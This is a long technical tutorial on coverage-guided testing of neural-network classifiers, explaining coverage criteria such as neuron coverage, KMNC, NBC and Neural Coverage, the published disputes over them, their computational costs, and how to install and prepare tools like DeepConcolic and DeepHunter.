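# Coverage-guided testing tools for neural networks: generating, saving and judging test inputs from the command line

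## What coverage-guided testing of a neural network is

Coverage-guided testing looks for errors in a trained neural network by generating inputs that trigger internal behavior earlier tests did not. A tool starts from ordinary inputs that the network already classifies correctly, alters them, and runs the network on the altered versions. It keeps the inputs that exercise some part of the network for the first time and flags the ones that the network gets wrong. The method comes from software engineering, where testers have long measured how much of a program their tests run. Researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017 and released new tools every year from then to at least 2024.

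### Classifiers, activations and adversarial examples

The network under test is usually a classifier: it takes an input such as an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, set out the arithmetic. A network consists of layers of neurons. The first layer holds the input, for instance one number per pixel. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, then adds up the products together with a constant called the bias:

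u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, the neuron then applies an activation function, most often ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU leaves a positive u unchanged and replaces a negative u with 0. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The output layer has one neuron per label, and the network's answer is the label whose neuron has the largest value. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during testing.

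Sun and colleagues use an example network small enough to calculate by hand. Two input values, x₁ and x₂, feed three hidden neurons, which feed three more, and all biases are zero. Before ReLU, the first three neurons compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For the input (0.1, 0), their activations after ReLU are 0.4, 0 and 0, and those of the next three are 0.8, 1.2 and 0. This input therefore activates three of the six hidden neurons.

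Small changes to an input can change a network's answer when they should not. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design for self-driving cars. The network correctly steers left when shown a photograph of a bend in the road, but steers right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy. DAVE-2 outputs a steering angle, but classifiers, which output labels, fail in the same way. An adversarial example is a valid input, close to a correctly classified one, that the network labels differently. A network is robust if small changes that should not matter do not change its answer. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) is the manual for a set of tools, including DeepConcolic, that mainly check robustness.

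### Why a test set and code coverage say little

Developers normally split their labelled data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Inputs that are rare in the data are therefore rare in the test set too. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture of a clown would strongly activate both neurons. If the network classifies the clown as a car, a random test set will probably not reveal the error, because the set will probably contain no clowns.

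Pei and colleagues' measurements on real networks support this. Three small LeNet networks that read handwritten digits scored between 98.3% and 99.0% on MNIST, the standard collection of digit images. Yet the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images pushed only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of their neurons above the activation threshold the team chose. In the team's networks that detect malicious PDF files, however, an ordinary test set reached every neuron. Collecting more data would help with rare cases, but only as fast as people can label it.

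Programmers check for untested behaviour by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This measure is close to useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs through all of the code, a short series of multiplications and additions, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of fifteen networks and got 100% line coverage every time. The same ten inputs pushed at most 33.1% of any network's neurons above a threshold of 0.75, and only 0.3% in ResNet50, a large image classifier. The share of neurons above the threshold can therefore still rise when code coverage is already at its maximum. Pei and colleagues take this as proof that counting neurons is the better measure, but the results don't show whether raising the count finds errors.

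### Where the idea comes from

The simplest form of code coverage is statement coverage, which requires each statement of a program to run at least once. Coverage matters because random inputs can miss whole regions of a program. Suppose a program checks a secret four-byte code one byte at a time, and a bug can be reached only by passing the last check. Finding it by blind guessing takes about four billion tries on average. A tester who sees which guesses pass one more check, and builds on those, needs a few thousand.

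Coverage-guided fuzzing tests a system by automatically running it on many mutated inputs and using coverage to choose which ones to mutate further. Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer of this kind, in 2013. According to *The afl-fuzz approach*, AFL loads the user's sample files into a queue, takes the next one, trims it as far as it can without changing the tested program's behaviour, and mutates it repeatedly. Any mutant that triggers a new transition inside the tested program joins the queue to be mutated in turn. AFL sets aside inputs that crash or hang the tested program, because they probably reveal bugs.

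A stricter ancestor comes from aviation. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, concerns the points where a program makes a choice. It requires tests which show that every condition feeding the choice can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues explain it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
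|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision changes. Tests 3 and 4 isolate b = 0 in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate c ≠ 4. Tests 1 and 2 alone give each condition and the decision both values, but they don't show which condition changed the decision. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) notes that the aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC only at level A, the level for software whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing. NASA asks for 100% MC/DC of its own safety-critical code, and cites comparable standards for cars and nuclear plants.

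DeepXplore brought the idea to neural networks in October 2017. Its central measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC in the same year by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons that feed it as the conditions.

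In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) searched seven databases for work published between October 2017 and April 2025 and kept 89 papers: 55 from conferences, 32 from journals and 2 preprints. They excluded papers that only demonstrate a tool, so the count doesn't show how much software is available. Most of the studies test image classifiers, many of them small. MNIST appears in 64 studies and LeNet networks in 50, and the LeNet versions that Pei and colleagues tested have between 52 and 268 neurons. Larger image classifiers are also common, but networks for text, speech or control are studied far less, and work on generative models is rare.

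### The common loop

A test target is one internal behaviour of the network that a test should trigger, such as the activation of a particular neuron. A seed input is an existing, correctly classified input that the tool uses to make new ones. Nearly all the tools run some version of the following loop.

```
tests    = seed inputs
covered  = targets that the seed inputs already exercise
failures = empty

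repeat until coverage reaches its goal or the limit runs out:
    pick a seed from tests (or a target not yet in covered)
    make a new input x from the seed
    if x is not a valid input:
        discard x and start the next round
    if the network's answer to x is wrong:
        add x to failures
    if x exercises a target not yet in covered:
        add x to tests
        add its targets to covered

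report coverage, tests and failures
```

The limit may be a length of time or a maximum number of search steps (an iteration limit), and tools differ in what they count as a step. They also differ in which inputs they keep. DeepXplore, for example, saves a new input only if it produces a wrong answer, whereas DeepConcolic keeps any valid input that meets its target.

The toy network shows one pass through the loop. With a threshold of 0, the seed (0.1, 0) activates three of the six hidden neurons, so neuron coverage is 50%. Suppose the target is the neuron that computes −2x₂. Lowering x₂ from 0 to −0.1 raises that neuron's activation to 0.2 and also raises the last neuron of the next layer from 0 to 0.5. Coverage is now five out of six, and the new input joins the tests. Full coverage does not guarantee thorough testing, since just two inputs, (0, 1) and (0, −1), together activate all six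 neurons. Sun and colleagues criticize the measure for the same reason. They say a few training inputs can reach 100% coverage on real networks, although a higher threshold makes that much harder.

Berthier and colleagues identify three choices that define a tool: the coverage criterion, the search method and the test oracle.

The coverage criterion sets the targets and the way to count how many the tests exercise. Neuron coverage is the simplest criterion, and later ones are based on ranges of activation, combinations of neurons or whole layers.

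The search method produces the new input. To activate the neuron in the toy example, a mutation-based tool would make random changes to the seed, such as adding noise, until x₂ fell below zero. A gradient-based tool would calculate that the neuron's value rises by 2 for each unit x₂ falls, and would therefore lower x₂. A constraint solver would look for an input close to the seed that satisfies −2x₂ > 0. The three methods hardly differ with two inputs, but with thousands of pixels and many layers they differ greatly in how much computation they need and how reliably they reach a chosen target.

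The test oracle decides whether a generated input is valid and whether the network's answer to it is wrong. AFL can use a very crude oracle because crashes are easy to detect. A network that mistakes a face for a car returns a label as usual instead of crashing, so most tools look for errors by comparing outputs. Some assume that a small mutation leaves the correct label unchanged and count any change in the network's label as an error. DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for disagreement. Both methods can fail, because a mutation can turn a 4 into something a person would also read as a 9, and several networks can make the same mistake.

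Coverage-guided testing is easy to confuse with adversarial attacks and formal verification. An adversarial attack also makes small changes to inputs, but it aims only to produce a wrong answer, regardless of which neurons are involved. Formal verification tries to prove that no small change to a given input can alter the label. Berthier and colleagues point out that such proofs require a lot of computation and do not scale to the networks that testing can handle. Testing gives up this guarantee to handle those networks, so a run that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

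### The assumption behind the method

Coverage-guided testing assumes that exercising more of a network's internal behaviour exposes more errors. For ordinary programs, a weak version of this assumption is almost trivially true, since a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Even there, coverage is a proxy for software quality, which nobody can measure directly. Hayhurst and colleagues attribute the reliance on coverage partly to the lack of any objective test measure of that quality.

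The argument for coverage is weaker for neural networks than for ordinary programs. A program's bug is in particular lines of code, but a network computes a wrong label from a sum over thousands of weights, and no single neuron need be at fault. It is also unclear whether activating a new neuron brings the search closer to a mistake, as passing one more check brings a fuzzer closer to a bug behind the last check. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, so newly active neurons mean newly tested rules. As evidence, they compared pairs of MNIST images in a network of 268 neurons, about 84 of which are active for any one image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. This shows that activations depend on what is in the image, but the experiment did not test whether they also depend on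 whether the network labels it correctly.

Researchers dispute whether coverage is connected to errors or robustness in neural networks. Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing published from 2019 onwards, and several found only a weak connection or none. Guo and colleagues associate a dip in new papers in 2021 with growing doubt about the existing coverage criteria. Publication picked up again from 2022, and many of the new papers proposed criteria meant to answer those doubts.

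## Choosing what the tests should cover

A tester has to choose a coverage criterion before running a tool, because the criterion determines which new inputs the tool keeps and when coverage is complete. Guo and colleagues list more than 40 criteria for feed-forward networks alone, many of them variants of a few basic ideas.

In the formulas below, S is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, and φ(x, n) is the activation of neuron n on test x. |X| is the size of a set X.

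### Criteria for single neurons

For a threshold t that the tester chooses, neuron coverage (NC) is

NC = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for some x in S}| / |N|

This measure records only whether each neuron has ever gone above the threshold, so activating a neuron again, even at a different level, adds no coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed more detailed records. It runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation, lowₙ and highₙ. Three criteria use this activation profile.

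K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range, from lowₙ to highₙ, into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts activations outside the range. Each neuron has two targets, one below lowₙ and one above highₙ:

NBC = (neurons pushed above highₙ + neurons pushed below lowₙ) / (2 × |N|)

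Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) uses only the upper target:

SNAC = (neurons pushed above highₙ) / |N|

Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 10. One test produces the activations (1, 0, 11) and another produces (5, 0, 3).

| Criterion | What the two tests cover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | neurons 1 and 3 | 2/3 |
| KMNC, five sections | 0–2 and 4–6 for neuron 1; 0–2 for neuron 2; 2–4 for neuron 3 | 4/15 |
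| NBC | above 10 for neuron 3 | 1/6 |
| SNAC | above 10 for neuron 3 | 1/3 |

Neuron 2 never becomes active, so it adds nothing to NC, but its activation of 0 still fills a section for KMNC. The activation of 11 is outside the range, so it adds nothing to KMNC. NBC and SNAC both count this activation and differ only in what they divide by. If these are ReLU neurons, their activations can't fall below 0, so three of the six NBC targets are unreachable and no test set can score more than 50% on NBC.

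Ma and colleagues want both kinds of criterion because they expect errors inside the usual range as well as outside it. The training data score zero on NBC and SNAC by construction, so any score above zero means that some input pushed at least one neuron's output outside the range seen in training. That input may be a rare but legitimate case or nonsense, so a tester who uses NBC or SNAC needs a strict rule for which inputs are valid.

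### Criteria for layers and connections

Ma and colleagues also rank the neurons within each layer. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC = |{n in N : n is in its layer's top k for some x in S}| / |N|

In the three-neuron example with k = 1, neuron 3 is the most active on one test and neuron 1 on the other, so TKNC is 2/3. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns (TKNP), counts the different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers, which is two in this example. Neither measure needs training data.

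Sign-sign coverage is Sun and colleagues' version of MC/DC. Its targets are pairs of neurons (a, b), with a in one layer and b in the next. Two tests cover a pair if

- a changes sign between the tests,
- b changes sign between the tests, and
- no other neuron in a's layer changes sign.

The score is the fraction of pairs covered. In a ReLU network, a change of sign means the neuron switches between active and inactive. In Sun and colleagues' toy network, lowering x₂ from 0 to −0.1 switched on one neuron in each hidden layer and left the rest as they were, so the two inputs cover one of the nine pairs between these layers. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, which makes the criterion strictly more demanding, though this does not show that it finds more errors.

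TensorFuzz, a fuzzing tool from 2019, treats the activations of a whole layer as one point in space. If an input's point is farther than a chosen distance from all earlier points, it starts a new cluster. Coverage is the number of clusters.

Surprise coverage compares each test with the training data. It assigns the test a surprise value, which is higher the less its activations resemble those seen in training. The variants measure resemblance by likelihood, by a ratio of distances, or by Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the training activations vary together. The tester chooses a maximum surprise value U and divides the range from 0 to U into m equal buckets:

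surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test) / m

With U = 10 and five buckets, two tests with surprise values of 1 and 7 score 2/5. According to Guo and colleagues, the reasoning is that a good test set ranges from inputs much like the training data to inputs very unlike it.

DeepConcolic has a criterion of its own based on what Berthier and colleagues call hidden features. The tool runs training data through the network and applies a standard method such as principal component analysis to each layer. This finds the few directions in which the layer's activations vary most. DeepConcolic treats each direction as a feature, splits its values into intervals, and links the features of successive layers in a Bayesian network, a graph of connected probability tables. Bayesian-network feature coverage (BFC) is

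BFC = (feature intervals that the tests exercise) / (all feature intervals)

A stricter version, feature-dependence coverage (BFdC), counts combinations of an interval in one layer with intervals in the layer before. Berthier and colleagues extracted three features from each of three layers of a clothing classifier and split each feature into five intervals, giving 45 targets. A hundred random test images covered 39 of them, or 86.7%. However, the three features captured only 16.6% of the variation in the first layer and 18.6% in the second, so most of the variation in those layers cannot affect the score.

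Causal coverage, from 2023, treats the network as a graph whose edges run from each neuron to those it feeds. It measures how many of these edges the tests reveal:

causal coverage = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

E is the set of edges in the network, and Ê is the set that a statistical procedure recovers from the tests. To check the edge from neuron a to neuron b, the procedure scales down the other neurons that feed b, most strongly those that vary most closely with a. It then recalculates b and adds the edge to Ê if the result still depends on a.

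### How thresholds and layers change the score

Most of these criteria have settings, and adjusting a setting can change the score more than adding tests does. In the three-neuron example, raising the threshold from 0 to 6 lowers neuron coverage from 2/3 to 1/3, and using ten sections instead of five lowers KMNC from 4/15 to 4/30.

The effect is just as large in real networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran 5,000 correctly classified texts through several language models and averaged the scores over four classification tasks:

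| Model | NC, threshold 0.25 | NC, threshold 0.50 | NC, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 99.9% | 83.0% |
| T5 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 37.1% |

At a threshold of 0.25, a coverage-guided search on BERT would have nothing left to look for.

KMNC has the opposite problem. On the small digit classifier LeNet-1, Ma and colleagues found that the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 64.5% of the sections with k = 1,000 but only 37.3% with k = 10,000. Scores fall partly because each test can reach only one section per neuron, so a set with fewer tests than sections can never score 100%. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, Ma and colleagues reported 13.5% using 5,000 images and k = 10,000, when the highest possible score was 50%.

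Ma and colleagues also tried widening the range that NBC treats as normal. LeNet-1 scored 43.3% with the exact training limits, 17.3% with limits half a standard deviation further out, and 8.7% with limits a full standard deviation further out. So most of the activations that left the original range left it only slightly.

The number of top-k patterns depends more on the size of the network than on k. With k = 1, Ma and colleagues found only 76 patterns in LeNet-1 from 10,000 MNIST images, but 4,999 patterns from 5,000 images in both VGG-19 and the still larger ResNet-50. When nearly every image has its own pattern, the number of patterns is little more than a count of the inputs, and a tool that used this criterion would keep almost all of them.

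Changing the bucket width can even change which of two test sets scores higher. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) compared real film reviews with an equally large set made by shuffling the words of just 100 reviews. They counted how many surprise buckets each set covered that the training data had not. With the Mahalanobis version and buckets of width 1, the real reviews added 101 buckets and the shuffled ones 97. With buckets of width 10, the real reviews added 18 and the shuffled ones 22.

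The choice of layers matters because layers differ greatly in size. In Berthier and colleagues' clothing classifier, the three layers that DeepConcolic can use for neuron coverage have 21,632, 5,184 and 100 neurons. The first layer accounts for 80% of the combined coverage score. The last, which is closest to the decision, accounts for less than 0.4%, so leaving all its neurons inactive would barely change the score. Reporting each layer separately avoids this problem. DeepConcolic's `--layers` option sets which layers to count, and Berthier and colleagues advise setting it by hand.

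Researchers disagree on what counts as a neuron. Ma and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in 176 layers of ResNet-50, while Yuan and colleagues count 27,560 in 54 layers. An image filter produces one number for each position in the image. DeepConcolic counts every position as a neuron, but many other implementations pool the positions into one value per filter. Averaging the positions can hide a strong response. If a filter outputs 8 at one of 81 positions and 0 at the rest, its average is about 0.1, below all the usual thresholds. Ren and colleagues similarly average over the words of a text. Coverage percentages from different tools are comparable only if the tools use the same criterion, settings, layers and definition of a neuron.

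### Neural Coverage and the case against thresholds

Yuan and colleagues object to thresholds whatever value is chosen. A program either runs a statement or doesn't, but a neuron below the threshold still passes its activation on and can still affect the answer. Judging each neuron separately also misses how the activations in a layer vary together. They trained a digit classifier with a layer of two neurons and plotted that layer's activations. Images of the digit 1 were enough to saturate the layer's neuron coverage, so adding images of the other nine digits could not have raised the score. Boundary criteria miss an unusual combination of activations if each activation is within its neuron's normal range.

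Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It should take account of correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It should take account of which regions of that distribution are dense and which are sparse.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
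6. It should be computable with matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly.
7. It should be cheap to update when a new test arrives.
8. It should preferably have no settings for the user to choose.

They judge that none of twelve earlier criteria meets all eight requirements, but that their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), does. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements and designed NLC to meet them.

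NLC measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how strongly they vary together. The covariance of two neurons a and b is

cov(a, b) = average of (a − average of a) × (b − average of b)

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m² covariances and divides by m². The score for the network is the sum over its layers:

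NLC = Σ over layers (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

In the three-neuron example, the variances are 4, 0 and 16. Neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of −8, whose absolute value is counted twice in the sum, and every other covariance is 0. The total is 4 + 0 + 16 + 8 + 8 = 36, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of 4. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold, section count or bucket width, but has no obvious way to tell whether 4 is high.

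### What Kim and colleagues object to

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, accept that thresholds divide activations artificially, but argue that abandoning thresholds makes NLC lose properties essential to a coverage criterion.

Adding tests should never lower coverage, because a new test can't undo what earlier tests exercised, but it can lower NLC. Suppose two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10, so that its variance is 100. Two more tests give +5 and −5. The variance is now (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did and more. A neuron's variance falls whenever a new activation is within about one standard deviation of the average, as most are. Ren and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples to their 5,000 texts lowered plain NLC on all three models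 in the table above.

Yuan and colleagues knew of the problem, so they update NLC only when a new test raises it (Ren and colleagues call this version NLC+). This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the tool ignores +5 and −5. If the same four tests run with +5 and −5 first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the larger activations are added.

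Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters by shuffling the test set 20 times for each of three image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These are worst cases, and for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the gap was 4.22%, the standard deviation was only about 1% of the average score. Still, shuffling alone could produce a difference of a few per cent between two test sets.

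NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't convert it into a percentage of targets reached or use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues say developers should try to make it as high as possible. That is enough for a search tool, which only has to check whether an input raised the score, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a network has been tested enough. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to requirements 1 and 8, because without thresholds or other settings there is no finite list of targets. They leave open whether another continuous measure, perhaps one based on volume, could avoid the problem.

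There are two further objections to the formula. The first is that adding up the entries in a table of covariances loses the information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two tables for three neurons that each have a variance of 4. In one, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with both neuron 1 and neuron 3. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 with each other. All other covariances are 0, and both tables add up to 16. The second objection is that the sum counts every covariance twice but every variance only once.

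Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which is 56 for one table and 48 for the other. They concede that it is slower to compute and leaves the main problems unsolved. They don't discuss another drawback, which is that many real layers would score zero. The determinant is zero whenever a neuron's activation never changes, as with neuron 2 in the three-neuron example, or when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests.

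The other objection is that NLC adds up values from layers whose activations differ in scale. In every case that Kim and colleagues checked, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so a criterion meant to describe every layer mostly describes the last one. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Finally, they criticize the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had no independent way to know which test sets were thorough, so they built sets of supposedly known diversity and checked whether each criterion ranked them correctly. Yuan and colleagues expected the real test set to rank first, followed by a set ten times as large, made by adding random noise to 100 test images, and then a set of the original size made in the same way. For film reviews, they shuffled words instead of adding noise. NLC ranked the three review sets as expected, with scores of 1,279.81, 132.99 and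 11.01.

Kim and colleagues reply that a diverse test set doesn't necessarily have good coverage, since a set made up entirely of odd cases can miss most of what the network normally does. There is also no single correct measure of diversity, because two images that look alike to a person can produce very different activations. They compared average histograms of neuron activations on CIFAR-10, using a divergence that is 0 for identical histograms. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full test set by only 0.00006, while 100 images from a single cluster differed by 0.011. A similar average doesn't make 100 images as varied as 10,000, so this is weak evidence that Yuan and colleagues ranked the sets wrongly, but it does show that a reasonable measure can fail to distinguish the sets.

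Kim and colleagues make the same objection to ranking test sets by their ability to reveal faults. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that the ordinary test set should reveal more faults than a set of slightly perturbed images that the network still classified as before. Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of set on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the perturbed images 46, a small difference but the reverse of the assumed order.

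NLC does not do especially well even by its authors' own standard. When Ren and colleagues repeated the diversity ranking on language models, plain NLC produced the expected order in one of five cases, while NBC and SNAC did so in all five. NLC always ranked the real texts first, and its only mistakes were in the order of the two artificial sets. Despite their objections, Kim and colleagues consider Yuan and colleagues' other main experiment, which used NLC to guide the generation of inputs, properly designed.

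### What the criteria cost

Every criterion requires running the network on all the tests. Ren and colleagues compare how much extra computation each one needs. In their comparison, s is the number of tests, r the number of training inputs, m the number of neurons, nᵢ the number of neurons in layer i, and e the number of connections.

| Criterion | Memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| NC | m | s × m |
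| KMNC | (2 + k) × m | s × k × m + r × m |
| NBC | 3 × m | 2 × s × m + r × m |
| SNAC | 3 × m | s × m + r × m |
| TKNC | m | s × Σ nᵢ log nᵢ |
| NLC | Σ nᵢ² | s × Σ nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)/2 + s × m |
| Causal coverage | Σ nᵢ² over the chosen layers | as for NLC over the chosen layers, plus e and the independence tests |
| Sign-sign coverage | m + e | s × (s − 1) × m² |

For a ResNet50 with 26,570 neurons, 50,000 training images and 10,000 tests, neuron coverage needs about 270 million comparisons. NBC and SNAC also need a few hundred million, plus 1.3 billion steps to make the activation profile, which the tester can then reuse. Sign-sign coverage compares every test with every other and needs about 7 × 10¹⁶ steps, which would take more than two years at a billion steps per second. Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments, along with the top-k criteria, and Yuan and colleagues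 also found it infeasible on modern networks. DeepConcolic can still use it because it looks for one pair at a time instead of checking all pairs of existing tests.

KMNC takes less computation than a reader might expect from the table. Its sections are all the same width, so a program can find the right one with a single division instead of checking all k.

Ren and colleagues' comparison does not include surprise coverage. Yuan and colleagues point out that the likelihood and distance-ratio versions of surprise coverage compare each new test with the activations of every training input. The distance-ratio version took more than 12 hours to assess one ImageNet test set, while criteria whose updates need little computation took minutes. The Mahalanobis version avoids these comparisons but stores a table of covariances for every class. For all 27,560 neurons of a ResNet50 and 1,000 classes,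 the tables would hold about 760 billion numbers.

For criteria that need less computation, speed can depend more on the code than on the formula. Yuan and colleagues found that the published implementations mostly used slow loops, and that calculating coverage took over 80% of the testing time. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

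Someone who needs a coverage goal should choose a criterion with a fixed list of targets, and should choose the threshold, layers and other settings before seeing any scores. If the seed inputs already score close to 100%, as happens after a single input in one of DeepConcolic's examples, the settings are too easy to satisfy. A search tool that only has to decide whether to keep an input can also use a measure without a maximum. A high score on any of these criteria may or may not predict errors.

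| Criterion | What it needs | When it saturates | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | a threshold | early if the threshold is low | cheapest to compute and easiest to explain |
| KMNC | an activation profile and k | early with few sections; never with more sections than tests | still separates test sets when NC is full |
| NBC | an activation profile | at 50% if every neuron's range starts at a ReLU's minimum of 0 | picks out activations that training never produced |
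| SNAC | an activation profile | rarely, since every neuron must exceed its training maximum | works like NBC, without the unreachable lower targets |
| TKNC | k | early in small networks | needs no training data or threshold |
| TKNP | k | no practical maximum; nearly every input is new in a large network | separates inputs in small networks |
| Sign-sign coverage | ReLU layers and pairs of tests | hardly ever | checks one neuron's influence on another |
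| Surprise coverage | training activations, an upper limit and a bucket count | when every bucket contains a test | rewards a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs |
| BFC | training data, and a number of features and intervals | early with few intervals | has a short list of targets based on how the training data vary |
| NLC | no settings; training data are optional | never, as it has no maximum | registers spread and correlation, and can guide a search |
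| Causal coverage | a choice of layers and a statistical test | far off; below 3% with Ren and colleagues' 5,000 texts | looks at influence between neurons, not just activity |

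## Preparing the model, the seeds and the rules for valid inputs

Most of these tools are research software from several years ago, so preparation usually starts with installing an old version of Python. The tester then tells the tool which layers to measure, supplies seed inputs, and limits how much a new input may differ from its seed. These limits deserve the most care because they determine which wrong answers the tool counts as failures.

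### The software environment

Berthier and colleagues give full installation instructions for DeepConcolic, dated March 2021. The tester downloads the `tutorial` branch of the repository, enters its directory and builds a separate environment with Conda, a package manager:

```
conda create --name deepconcolic python==3.7
conda activate deepconcolic
```

Conda then installs OpenCV, NLTK, Matplotlib and torchvision, and `pip3` installs 18 more packages, including Keras and TensorFlow. The instructions fix the versions of NumPy (1.19.5), SciPy (1.4.1) and pomegranate (0.14), a library for Bayesian networks. They set only a minimum version for TensorFlow (2.4) and none for Keras, so a fresh installation may fetch releases that the developers never tried. The developers' logs show TensorFlow 2.4.0 and PuLP 2.4, the library that calls the constraint solver, so those versions are the safest to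 request. If the installation worked, `python3 -m deepconcolic.main -h` prints the list of options. Older instructions use a file called `deepconcolic.py` instead, with different names for some options (`--cond-ratio` later became `--mcdc-cond-ratio`).

Other tools are harder to get running. The developers of one public copy of DeepHunter, a 2019 fuzzer for image classifiers, tested it on Python 2.7, which has had no official updates since 2020. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the original TensorFuzz repository as archived and last changed on 25 September 2018, 19 days after its creation. The developers call TensorFuzz "still a prototype" in its README. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) comes with a more recent framework, a modified version of DeepHunter that the researchers ran on Ubuntu 22.04.

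DeepConcolic reads models in Keras's H5 format and can't load a PyTorch model. To test one, a developer has to rebuild it:

1. Define the same layers in Keras, inside the old environment.
2. Export the PyTorch weights as plain NumPy arrays and reorder them. PyTorch stores an image filter's weights as (output channels, input channels, height, width), while Keras expects (height, width, input channels, output channels). Weight tables for fully connected layers need transposing.
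3. Reorder the inputs of the first fully connected layer after the image layers, because the two frameworks flatten images in a different order.
4. Run a few hundred inputs through both versions and compare the raw outputs as well as the labels.
5. Save the Keras version as an H5 file.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) rebuilt TensorFlow classifiers in PyTorch and copied the weights so that five tools could test equivalent networks. Porting does not remove a tool's restrictions on architecture. DeepConcolic, for example, handles only feed-forward classifiers, and its neuron and sign-sign coverage work only on layers with ReLU outputs. Many current networks use other activation functions.

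### Layers, profiles and the solver

DeepConcolic's `--layers` option takes the names of the layers to test. The neuron coverage it reports depends on whether the model file stores ReLU in separate layers. Berthier and colleagues' clothing classifier has separate ReLU layers, and a single seed covered about 36% of its neurons. Their classifier for human activity, which reads smartphone sensor data, has ReLU built into its main layers. DeepConcolic counted every neuron in those layers as active, so one seed covered 479 of 482 neurons, all but three output neurons. A model rebuilt for DeepConcolic should therefore have ReLU in its own layers.

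In MindSpore Armour, Huawei's security library for its MindSpore framework, this choice is made in the network's code. The example in the library's source code, *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing 源代码*, has a network that passes the outputs of five layers to `TensorSummary`, an operation that records them.

Criteria based on the range of training activations also need an activation profile. For DeepHunter, Xie, Chen and colleagues give the command in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*:

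```
python profile.py -model model -train train_data -o profile_file
```

They ask for this step before KMNC, NBC, SNAC or TKNC, although TKNC's formula uses no training data. According to Vekariya and colleagues, a profile holds each neuron's mean, squared mean, standard deviation, and lowest and highest activation. For surprise coverage, it also holds density estimates and covariance tables. These values depend on the network's weights, so retraining makes the profile obsolete. The training images must be scaled the same way as the test images, or ordinary tests will appear to fall outside the normal range.

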